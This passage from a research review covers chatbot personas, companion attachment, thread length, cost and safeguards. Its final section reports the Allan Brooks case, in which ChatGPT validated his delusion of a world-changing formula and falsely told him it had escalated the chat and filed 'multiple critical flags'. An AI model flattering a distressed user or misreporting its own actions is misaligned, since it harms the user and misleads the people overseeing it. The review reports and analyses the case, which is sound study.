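People varied a lot in how human they found Replika. Those who most wanted company on the first day tended to see it as more human-like later (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Loneliness on the first day had almost no correlation with how human-like they found it (0.03). This refines the three-factor theory's idea that people who lack company see minds in machines. Wanting company at that moment mattered here more than being lonely, and many lonely people may have stopped looking for company.

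Participants who found Replika more human-like also reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better. Guingrich and Graziano combined these findings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through an intermediate step:

- Each extra point of wanting company went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism.
- Each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more reported social impact.
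- Multiplying the two gives 0.16, a little over half of the total relationship of 0.29 between wanting company and social impact.

This resembles the chain from perceiving a partner to changing one's behaviour, but the evidence is not experimental, because people were randomly assigned to use Replika, not to see it as human. A tendency to give high ratings would also produce the second link. The word-game players show some sign of this, since those who attributed more human qualities to a crossword also reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.33). The first link did not appear in that group.

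The follow-up is more relevant to long threads. After the study ended and nobody was paying them to continue, 14 of 65 Replika users kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players. Four weeks later, six people were still chatting with Replika and 26 were still playing. Replika is built to seem like a person, but it was much less habit-forming than Wordle for people who hadn't chosen it.

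The study can't rule out that human-likeness brought people back, because it had no plain chatbot for comparison and word games easily become a daily routine. It would help to know whether the people who found Replika most human-like were the ones who stayed, but the study's seven hypotheses did not cover this, and 14 people would be too few to test it.

### A chatbot that imitated its users

Some attempts to make a chatbot more personal have the opposite effect. People tend to speak more alike as they talk to each other, and pairs who do this more usually get on better. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether a chatbot could build rapport in the same way. The 162 participants who remained after exclusions each talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes.

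For half of the participants, the chatbot kept to one style, with instructions to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". For the others, a program analysed small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages before each reply. It then adjusted the model's instructions, for instance to make it sound more casual. The researchers also varied the chatbot's picture. A third of participants saw none, a third picked one of seven cartoon animals, and a third described an animal for an image generator to draw, such as a wise old owl with reading glasses.

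The imitation worked technically, in that the similarity between the chatbot's and the user's use of small words held up better than in the fixed-style group, where it declined as the conversation went on. But participants rated the fixed-style chatbot as more human-like, more personal and more satisfying. They even thought it adapted to them more, rating it 4.14 out of 5, against 3.74 for the chatbot that did adapt. That difference is 0.48 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect, and the difference in satisfaction was 0.35 standard deviations.

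Brandt and Wang call this the adaptation paradox. They suggest that constant small adjustments made the chatbot's character seem inconsistent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The extra instructions may have made the replies worse in some other way, especially since the chatbot ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model.

The picture affected only rapport. Participants who had designed their own animal rated rapport at 3.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 for those who had picked a ready-made one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no picture. Both the picture and the style had small effects. The picture condition accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in rapport, and the style for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. The researchers tested seven outcomes, and neither effect (*p* = 0.013 and 0.009) would count as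 significant after a strict correction for that number, which lowers the threshold to 0.007 (0.05 / 7).

Letting users control a chatbot's manner openly may work better than hidden imitation. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust eight of the chatbot's traits, such as vibrancy and decency, during the conversation. Participants reported seeing the chatbot as more human-like and trusting it more. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to more and less human-like chatbots, so this finding needs follow-up before it can be treated as a measured effect.

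If people do prefer a settled character, that might affect whether they stay in one thread. A chatbot whose tone has changed over weeks of conversation may sound different in a new thread, and the user may miss the old manner. But a maker who gives the chatbot the same character everywhere removes that reason to stay. A single ten-minute chat can't show which effect is stronger.

### Why the results differ

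| Trial | What differed | People | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Warm or businesslike instructions | 9,586 new users | Free, for 18 days | More turns, sessions and files |
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | 981 paid participants | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | More time with the engaging voice, no consistent emotional effect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 155 paid participants | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | No overall social effect, fewer people continued than with the games |
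| Brandt and Wang | Animal picture, fixed or imitating style | 162 paid participants | One 10-minute chat | The fixed style seemed more human-like |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The two trials that compared warmer with cooler instructions for the chatbot and measured use both found that people used it more with the warmer instructions. The results disagree mostly about users' feelings, and people can talk longer without becoming attached, for example by answering a chatbot's friendly questions about a slide deck.

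The trials also differed in what they changed to make the chatbot more human-like. In the Agnes AI trial, the warmer chatbot also wrote longer replies and asked more questions. The imitation Brandt and Wang tested was meant to make the chatbot more like a human partner, but it lowered ratings of human-likeness, so the result is little evidence against human-like design.

Who took part also matters. The Agnes AI users had signed up for a chatbot, and the persona made no clear difference in the first session to those who opened with a task. The other three trials recruited people online and paid them. Many such participants probably treat a daily chat as a job and would do the required minutes whatever the chatbot was like. Any effect on returning is hard to see when people who would otherwise have stayed away are required to chat. The study of the companion chatbot Day had the same problem.

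Of the four trials here, only Agnes AI and the Replika follow-up recorded whether people came back by choice, and neither reports how many resumed an old thread instead of starting a new one. Ratings of the chatbot can't replace this missing data. In Cox and colleagues' study, visible "thinking" text made a chatbot seem warmer without clearly increasing people's wish to talk to it again.

### The missing trial

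No published experiment seems to have yet varied how human-like a chatbot is while letting users choose between threads. A company whose chatbot app has a thread list and a "new chat" button already has everything it needs to run one, and Agnes AI's experiment shows that a company can assign thousands of people to different personas.

The two versions of the chatbot should differ only in wording, like the plain and human-like answers about the dry cake. Their replies should have the same length and the same number of follow-up questions, which would avoid the main weakness of the Agnes AI design. The researchers should also randomly assign whether each user has cross-chat memory and whether the app opens on the last conversation or an empty page. Two options for each of the three features would make eight groups.

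The main outcome would be thread reuse, meaning whether a person who returns at least a day later types into an old thread or a new one. The subject of the message also matters, because a woman who goes back to her cake thread to ask about icing may only want to avoid explaining the cake again. She has almost no practical reason to look for that thread to ask about train times if she has cross-chat memory and the app opens on an empty page. If the human-like and plain versions differed in how often people reused threads for unrelated questions under these conditions, that would be the clearest sign that people return to a partner who seems to live in the thread.

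A warmer chatbot may change who comes back. This can raise the share of returning users who reuse an old thread, even if the warm wording doesn't change the choices of anyone who would have returned anyway. Suppose each version has 1,000 new users. With the plain version, 300 return and 90 of them use an old thread, which is 30 per cent. With the warm version, those 300 return and make the same choices, but 100 sociable people who would otherwise have left also return, and 60 of them use an old thread. The share is now 150 out of 400, or 37.5 per cent.

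The simplest remedy is to recruit established users who open the app nearly every day, so that almost all of them will return whichever version they get. The researchers should still report the number of visits to old and new threads for everyone they assigned to a version, including those who left. Established users will already have threads when the trial begins, so the count should cover only threads they start after that.

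How many people would it take? Suppose 30 per cent of users of the plain version return to an old thread, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. Counting one choice per person, the standard formula gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

people for each version, or about 2,750 in total. Finding out whether cross-chat memory changes the effect of the wording by five percentage points would take about four times as many, roughly 11,000. That is only slightly more than the number who took part at Agnes AI.

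At the end, a random part of each group should answer questions about how human the chatbot seemed, and whether a new thread felt like meeting the same partner or a different one. Asking only some of them, and only at the end, keeps the questions from influencing the choices. The answers would help to interpret the possible results:

| Effect of human-like wording on thread reuse | Most likely explanation |
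|---|---|
| Rises with and without cross-chat memory | Users feel that the partner belongs to the thread |
| Rises only without cross-chat memory | Users want the partner to remember them, in whatever thread |
| Falls with cross-chat memory | Users feel that they meet the same partner in every thread |
| No change, but more turns | The wording prolongs conversations without affecting the choice of thread |

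The trial should last at least a few months, because people can't become attached to a long conversation until they have had one. At Agnes AI, the average thread had reached only 11 turns after 18 days.

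## Attachment to a companion and the loss of continuity

People who have taken a chatbot as a friend or lover often talk to it for months or years, much longer than any of the experiments lasted. If a partner can seem to live in one thread, these people should find it hardest to leave. They also have more chances than most users to find out what they were attached to, because threads fill up, companies replace models and services close. They may lose a thread but still have the same model, or keep all their old messages but get different answers from a new model. Their reactions to these losses give some idea of whether they take the partner to be the thread, the shared history, a manner of speaking or the model.

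### A thread as a home

Some people keep a separate thread for their relationship with a chatbot. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Chinese-speaking people in romantic or other close relationships with chatbots. Three kept threads and social media posts for the relationship, separate from their everyday use of AI. The paper describes these as shared "homes" for the relationship. Another participant opened her companion app only late at night, alone and with the lights off.

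However, a relationship's history can exceed a model's context window. One of the three had a history of more than five million words with her partner, several times what fits in a window of a million tokens. She used ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and neither could have processed the whole history at once, whichever thread she typed in.

Losing a treasured thread doesn't always end the relationship. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman lost part of her conversation with her companion on DeepSeek, and after an update the chat would not open at all. She wrote to the company and kept checking, and each time she found nothing it felt like "another major blow". She was still in the relationship when she took part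 in the study.

The longest attachment in these studies had little to do with any one thread. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study about the memory of AI companions, describes a participant who had been attached to one character for six or seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. The participant was using the companion app Xingye and had earlier used Character.AI, ChatGPT and Kimi. The participant had invented the character, which may have made it easier to move between apps, since much of the character existed in the participant's head.

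### Remembering what happened

Participants in Pang and colleagues' study consistently named memory as the main sign that they were still talking to the same partner. They expected the chatbot to know their preferences, shared experiences and private jokes. When it forgot, some explained the lapse as part of the story. One woman invented a car crash that had given her partner amnesia so she would not have to admit that the context window had run out.

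Other users lost interest in confiding. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study used to tell his companion on ChatGPT almost everything. After a quarrel with his mother, he didn't bother telling her about it, because "her context keeps breaking" and he would have had to explain the background again. Once he had to repeat himself even in the old thread, he had less reason to talk to the companion in any thread.

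Remembering more does not always make a companion better. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the participant had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another felt more continuity from a companion's gesture than from a statement that it remembered. An answer that takes the past into account may therefore suggest a lasting partner more than phrases such as "I remember you telling me" do.

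### The same messages, but a different companion

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. People could still read their old conversations, but new replies came from a different model.

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 in a Reddit community of the same name, which then had more than 27,000 members. They used software to group posts by meaning and a language model to describe the groups and label individual posts. About 17 per cent of the posts concerned model updates and loss. One person felt as if their heart had been "ripped" from their chest during a week without GPT-4o, and counted its return among the five best days of their life. Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access to it.

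*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the same community, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Participants found withdrawn models and new restrictions on what chatbots would say more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public.

Replika had a similar crisis in February 2023, when it removed erotic role-play. Users kept their accounts and companions, but some described the companions as "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized".

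These events are good evidence that keeping the old messages doesn't preserve the partner. They can't show how common such grief is, because people who barely noticed a change had little reason to post about it. They also can't show whether people missed the model itself or its manner of speaking, since both changed at once, and Replika's users had lost something they enjoyed as well as a familiar personality. These studies don't report whether people abandoned their old threads or kept using them. The InVivoGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected cover August 2025, so the researchers could compare thread reuse before and after the switch.

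Earlier complaints about Replika are weaker evidence than they first appear. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) examined 14,081 forum records from March 2017 to the start of 2021. About 6 per cent concerned lost progress, and half contained affectionate wording such as "I love" or "relationship". But the researchers identified this wording by keyword, which also catches "I love this app". People did complain about lost progress before today's language models, but the records end two years before the removal of erotic role-play.

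A companion can change its manner and still seem like the same companion to the user. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion on Claude that promised to love her forever, then refused intimate conversation after Anthropic tightened its restrictions. She reminded it of the promise and asked whether it was being dishonest. Her accusation makes sense only if she was still talking to the companion that had made the promise.

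### How people save a companion

Many users think of the companion as separate from the technology. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities for those about a companion ending or changing drastically. They read about 800 of these closely, stopping when further posts added no new patterns. One user, whose companion had moved to the companion app Kindroid, wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid". Others wrote about transferring a companion's "essence".

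In practice, users can carry a companion's essence into a new chat only as text. They commonly ask the chatbot to describe its own style, then save the description and add it to the instructions for future chats. One member of the Reddit community called this "voice DNA". Users can also write a summary of the relationship or save whole transcripts, then test the new chat by asking about something the two did together. If the answer sounds wrong, they correct it and revise the description.

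A style description can reproduce a companion's pet names and teasing but doesn't include the shared past. A transcript preserves that past word for word, but a long one may not fit in the context window, and a different model may continue it in a different tone. Some people run a model on their own computer so that no company can withdraw it, which requires suitable equipment and the skill to maintain it.

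Retelling the past can even be welcome. A member of the Reddit community advised others not to see it as wasted effort, because "each time you tell the story again, it strengthens intimacy". For someone who feels this way, having to re-explain things isn't a reason to stay in an old thread.

What people try to save depends on what they take the partner to be:

| What the user takes to be the partner | What threatens it | How the user may respond |
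|---|---|---|
| The thread | A length limit or a lost chat | Stays in that thread for as long as possible |
| The shared history | Failures of memory | Takes transcripts or summaries into new threads |
| The manner of speaking | New restrictions or a new model | Saves a style description and corrects the chatbot |
| The model | Its withdrawal | Looks for access to the same model, in any thread |

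Many people combine these views, but only the first gives them a reason to prefer one thread for its own sake. Strong attachment can therefore lead people either to stay in one thread or to make careful transfers across many.

Such transfers can leave even a devoted user with a low largest-thread share. Suppose a woman talks to her companion once a day for a year and moves it to a new thread at the start of each month. She returns to an existing thread in 353 of her 364 sessions after the first, so her thread reuse is 97 per cent. If her messages are spread evenly over the 12 threads, her largest-thread share is about 8 per cent, close to the median of about 6.5 per cent estimated from Moore and colleagues' logs.

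### When a copy counts as the same companion

The closures in China in 2026 led many people to attempt such transfers at the same time. New national rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July, and several large providers restricted or removed user-created characters. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts about the closures on the social media platform RedNote, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

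Users said Doubao had no option to export conversations, while Qianwen let them save their records but ended the chats. Some people kept the original account in case access returned and meanwhile talked to a copy of their companion elsewhere. Others thought that moving a companion betrayed the original. Some helped strangers sort and save their chat histories. One person was advised to rebuild a companion on their own computer but didn't have a computer, and another user suggested saving the records first so they could still rebuild it later.

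Yuan and colleagues found no fixed set of features that made people accept a new version of their companion. One user was satisfied when conversation flowed naturally and the companion still had details from earlier chats. Another noticed that the new version referred to events that had never happened. A third still received loving words but found no warmth in them. Voice and unprompted messages also mattered, and a companion with the right memories could seem wrong because it no longer wrote first. One user who rebuilt their companion's character and memories in a new setting felt that it had returned, while another user felt that they had lost their lover a second time.

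*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots, describes a user who copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. The researchers warn that moving the data does not necessarily move the relationship. A man quoted in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox" after he moved his companion to another platform.

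How people explain the change also seems to matter. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that those who blamed the company often believed the real companion was intact behind the restrictions, and kept trying to reach it. Those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to see the relationship as over. A small minority regarded the companion and the model as one. One of them thought a family of companions on GPT-5 could have all of GPT-4o's memories without being "the same beings", which implies that a transcript could not preserve the companion either.

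These verdicts may also change with time. Yuan and colleagues stopped collecting posts 26 days after the rules took effect, when some people were still waiting to see how a new version would turn out. Their record of the later discussions is also the least complete, because 14 of the 34 posts they had selected from after the shutdown were no longer public when they collected the comments.

### People who report benefits

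In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' collection, 25.4 per cent of posts described a clear overall benefit and 3.0 per cent overall harm. The most common specific benefit was less loneliness, in 12.2 per cent. These are shares of popular posts in a supportive community, so they can't show how many users benefit. A language model labelled the posts, and a second model's labels matched only moderately.

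Interviews give a better idea of how a companion can help. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study took her medication more regularly because her companion nudged her, and she felt she could be honest with it about her depression. A man who saw a therapist twice a week used his companions when he had an autistic meltdown between sessions, and could usually rejoin his family after about 20 minutes. Another woman called her relationship with her companion a "trial run". It encouraged her to talk to people, and she credited it with helping her make friends when she started college.

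Some of these benefits depend on continuity, since a companion that knows somebody's history can offer support without needing a long explanation. But people can benefit from change too. A woman in Pang and colleagues' study modelled her companion on a violent former boyfriend, whom she missed, and gradually reshaped it into a supportive partner. She reported dealing more calmly with complaints at work. She seems to have accepted a larger change in her companion's personality than many of those who grieved over an update, perhaps because the change was gradual and she had chosen it.

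Several of Pang and colleagues' participants also noticed that they were spending too much time with their companions and made more effort to see people. One used her companion to express feelings she couldn't share with anyone else, then applied what she had learned to her human relationships. However, the study accepted only people with an ongoing companion relationship, so it excluded those who had left in disappointment.

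### People who report distress or drift away

The same Reddit posts that described benefits also described emotional dependence (9.5 per cent), avoidance of human relationships (4.3 per cent) and suicidal thoughts (1.7 per cent). In Chen and Hiniker's study, one woman chatted from morning until she fell asleep, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. Another compared her relationship to "taking drugs", because she couldn't stay away from her companion for even a few days. Seven of the 16 participants had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven had gone back.

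Saved records can prolong the distress. A user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study kept loading archives of conversations and letters into new chats, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction. With the archives, the user could try again after every failure, so no failure established that the companion was gone.

Guilt may also keep people from leaving. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that relationships with chatbots lack natural endpoints, since a companion doesn't grow old or move away. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. One remedy they suggest is modeled on Tamagotchis, digital pets of the 1990s, some of which found a partner and left their owner without dying. Nobody has yet tested whether a happy departure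 would make it easier to leave a chatbot. The Replika user worried about abandoning the companion, and starting a new thread with it would have relieved that worry as well as continuing the old one.

Other people needed their companions less. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study lost interest when his exams ended. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup began spending more time with friends and deleted the app about two months later. The woman who had called her relationship a trial run first turned the romance into a friendship and then ended it, because she missed doing things together.

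Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who chose to end a relationship with a companion were more likely to move on than those who lost one to an update. Choosing to leave may help, but people who make that choice may also be readier to move on. One person who chose to leave set strict rules, including no "one last message", no replacement character and no going back to the chat.

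## What happens to answers, cost and safeguards as a thread grows

Some people stay in a thread because they feel they have a companion there, and others because they don't want to repeat details such as their diet. In both cases, the model receives the old messages. As the thread grows, each reply costs more to produce, answers can get worse, and the chatbot's safeguards may become less reliable.

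### The cost of rereading

Suppose every turn adds *t* tokens to a thread. The model then has *t* tokens to process in the first turn, 2*t* in the second and so on. Over *n* turns, the total is

*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If each turn is 500 tokens, or about 375 words, and the model rereads the whole thread at every turn, it processes 500 × 5,050, or about 2.5 million, tokens over a thread of 100 turns. Splitting the same 100 turns into ten threads of 10 reduces the total to 10 × 500 × 55, or 275,000. Both totals include the same 50,000 tokens of conversation, and the rest comes from rereading earlier turns. Pasting 500 tokens of background into each of the ten threads raises the total only to 325,000.

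The total text a model processes grows with roughly the square of the number of turns, so a chatbot that encourages people to keep talking becomes disproportionately expensive. At Agnes AI, where each user had a single thread, the warm persona raised the average from about 9.6 turns to 11.9, an increase of 24 per cent. If all turns were equally long and the app sent the whole thread each time, a user who made that increase would give the model about 50 per cent more text to process.

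Providers avoid much of this work by caching, which means saving the results of processing earlier text so the server can continue from there. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the long thread costs as much as about 300,000 new tokens and the ten short ones together cost as much as 72,500. This makes the long thread about four times as expensive instead of nine. But servers keep these results only for a limited time, so if someone returns after a week, the server will probably have to process the whole thread again.

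Caching doesn't eliminate the cost of old text either, because the model still has to process that text for every word it writes. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of generating text with three large open models with caching on. Each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much on a server set up for contexts of up to 256,000 tokens as on one limited to 16,000. Users rarely notice, since providers usually quote one price per token whatever the context length. At 500 tokens a turn, a thread reaches 16,000 tokens after 32 turns and 256,000 after 512. The difference therefore matters for a year-long companion thread, but hardly for the average ChatGPT thread in InVivoGPT, which had six turns.

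### What compaction saves and loses

Compaction can save more than caching alone. If the app replaced the thread with a 1,000-token summary every 20 turns, the 100-turn conversation would use about 650,000 tokens, including those used to make the summaries, instead of 2.5 million.

Belcak and colleagues tested compaction on long, multi-step tasks such as repairing software. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarise their progress whenever the context passed a set limit, sometimes as low as 6,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and the estimated cost was 2.2 to 8.8 times lower. On one set of programming problems, Claude did as well as it had with the full history even when it restarted after every action with only a summary.

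But a summary always leaves something out. Belcak and colleagues give the example of a model tracking coin tosses. If its summary has a fixed size, it must eventually lose some of the results, and it will fail when asked for one of them. One remedy is to store old messages outside the context and search them when necessary. *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) describes a chatbot memory that works this way. It can find messages that compaction has removed from the current thread, and it adds at most five passages to a request.

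These savings may not carry over to personal conversations. A repair task has a goal, which helps determine what the model should keep. When friends talk, they can't predict which details will matter later, such as a remark about an aunt's parrot that becomes a running joke.

### Old goals and old mistakes

A thread also preserves outdated, contradictory or irrelevant text, which can influence replies after the user has changed their mind. Barry and Hines describe this as "context pollution". The man with the diet plan might have wanted to lose weight in March but only to keep it steady by June. If he tells the chatbot, the model receives the new goal along with the old one, three months of its own advice to eat less, and any calorie counts that were wrong at the time. Tone can persist in the same way, because a model given two hundred jokey replies is likely to produce another.

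In three sample conversations by Barry and Hines, an average of 71.4 per cent of the tokens were obsolete by the end. They built these conversations around corrections and changes of plan, so the share in ordinary threads is probably lower.

Obsolete text only matters if it makes the answers worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related problem, in which a request arrives in pieces. They took 600 tasks, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, and split each instruction into parts. Another model played the user and revealed at most one part per turn. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting is revealed last, the model may already have answered "three hours" and must then change its answer to five.

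Fifteen models scored 39 per cent lower on average when they got an instruction in parts than when they got it all at once. Their best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. They tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

The results for GPT-4o on four of the tasks help to separate the causes:

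| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of the parts | 90.9 |
| One part at a time | 59.1 |
| One part at a time, then all the parts again at the end | 76.6 |

The model scored nearly as well with the list as with the original wording, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. In the last row, the final message again contained every part, but the model also had the earlier conversation in its context, and it scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. This is good evidence that old text can harm an answer even when the latest message contains everything the model needs.

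The drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found is not evidence that long threads are worse than short ones. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop appeared as soon as the instruction was split into two parts, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. Performance didn't drop when each turn added two more sentences to translate, since the models could handle those separately. A hundred unrelated questions in one thread may therefore harm the answers less than three messages about one badly explained spreadsheet. The study also used simulated users and tasks with checkable answers, so its figures don't apply to chatting with a companion.

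### Do newer models have the same problem?

Newer models still score lower when instructions come in parts, though the best of them lose less. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that worked with Agnes AI) repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but lost more than Luna, so the model that answers single questions best is not necessarily the one that loses least in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models that could retrieve documents also did worse on average when the question came in parts, whichever retrieval method they used.

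Developers can reduce the loss. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. The models then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the ability but misread what the user wants. The training result fits that view, since the small models improved without help from a stronger one.

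Real conversations show a similar early drop. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses 238 series of questions from patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, while GPT-4o and Gemini fell at the first follow-up and then levelled off. Part of the drop may come from follow-up questions being harder rather than from the longer thread. The levelling off is another sign that answers don't keep getting worse with every turn.

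*MIRAGE* (2026) comes closer to testing length itself, because its questions required models to find evidence from earlier in a conversation, at different depths and after compaction. GPT-5 used the right evidence for 76 of 100 questions in all three conditions. Smaller open models were less stable. Qwen3-VL-8B got 26 questions right early in a conversation, failed them deeper in, and got them right again after compaction. Shortening a thread can apparently help a weaker model find facts it missed in the long version.

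### When a long thread helps

Old replies can also help the model. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model regenerate its last answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed, but it caused 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded to fail.

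Some answers would have changed in any rerun, so Li and colleagues took 40 conversations in which one small model had done badly and compared blanking its replies with just trying again. Blanking helped considerably more overall, but the effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 22 points when the model had to issue commands to other software and fell by 13 points in programming, probably because a program builds on the code already in the thread.

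Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one removal improved the result in 64 per cent of them. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. An app that makes room by dropping the oldest messages will therefore sometimes discard useful ones and keep the reply that caused the trouble.

A long thread is most useful when its facts still hold and the next request builds on the last one. Maya's nut allergy matters as much in turn 200 as in turn 2. In the rule for staying or leaving, *H* was the expected harm from stale context. These results suggest that *H* depends more on how often the user has changed course and how many wrong answers the thread contains than on the number of messages. When a thread has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the chatbot to consolidate everything the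 user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. That is easy when the thread is about a spreadsheet, but a user who thinks the partner exists in the thread would still find it hard to leave, which the rule counts as *L*.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and direct people in crisis to help. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when somebody first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

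OpenAI did not explain why this happens. The model may be building on its own earlier replies, as it does with early wrong answers in a maths problem. Each reply might go only slightly further than the last, until the thread contains many examples of the chatbot behaving as it shouldn't. The experiments by Laban and Li and their colleagues make this plausible, but they didn't test safeguards.

By October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. Another update followed in May 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training that helps the model notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. It reports these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe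 response:

| Internal test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, which OpenAI doesn't give. A relative improvement of 50 per cent could be a rise from 20 to 30 safe responses in every 100, or from 60 to 90. A rate already above 95 per cent can't rise by half, so the tests in May were probably harder than those in October. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI made progress, but they don't measure how often safeguards still fail in ordinary long threads.

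The second row of the table involves safety summaries, a new ChatGPT feature. ChatGPT keeps short factual notes about earlier warning signs for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them.

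OpenAI needed this feature because starting a new thread has its own safety risk. The model may receive a worrying request without the earlier messages that made it worrying. A long thread keeps those warning signs in context, but the model may have drifted away from its training. Advice to keep threads short would reduce the risk of drift but, without something like these notes, increase the risk of missing warning signs.

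### Allan Brooks and a million words

The best-documented case of a long conversation going wrong is Allan Brooks's. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a hugely important mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange took 300 hours over about three weeks.

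Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to study the transcripts. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that Brooks eventually realised what had happened and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". It could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who answered his first report by explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

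Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that OpenAI could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot treats people in distress.

Brooks wrote 90,000 words of the conversation and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, according to a New York Times report reprinted as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Over nine tenths of the text was therefore the chatbot's own, the kind of text that led models astray in Li and colleagues' experiments. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the newspaper that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that they have wandered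 into absurdity and correcting course (excerpted in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*, 2025).

Brooks broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini had only as much of the history as he chose to give it, so a fresh start may have helped. But Gemini was also a different model, and the ChatGPT of that time was notoriously eager to agree with its users, so it might have flattered him in a short conversation too. It is also uncertain whether he kept to one thread. Nolan calls it a single conversation, but at roughly 1.4 million tokens it would overflow even a million-token window, and Adler refers to transcripts in the plural. Adler does think the length mattered, and he recommends that companies nudge users towards new chats.

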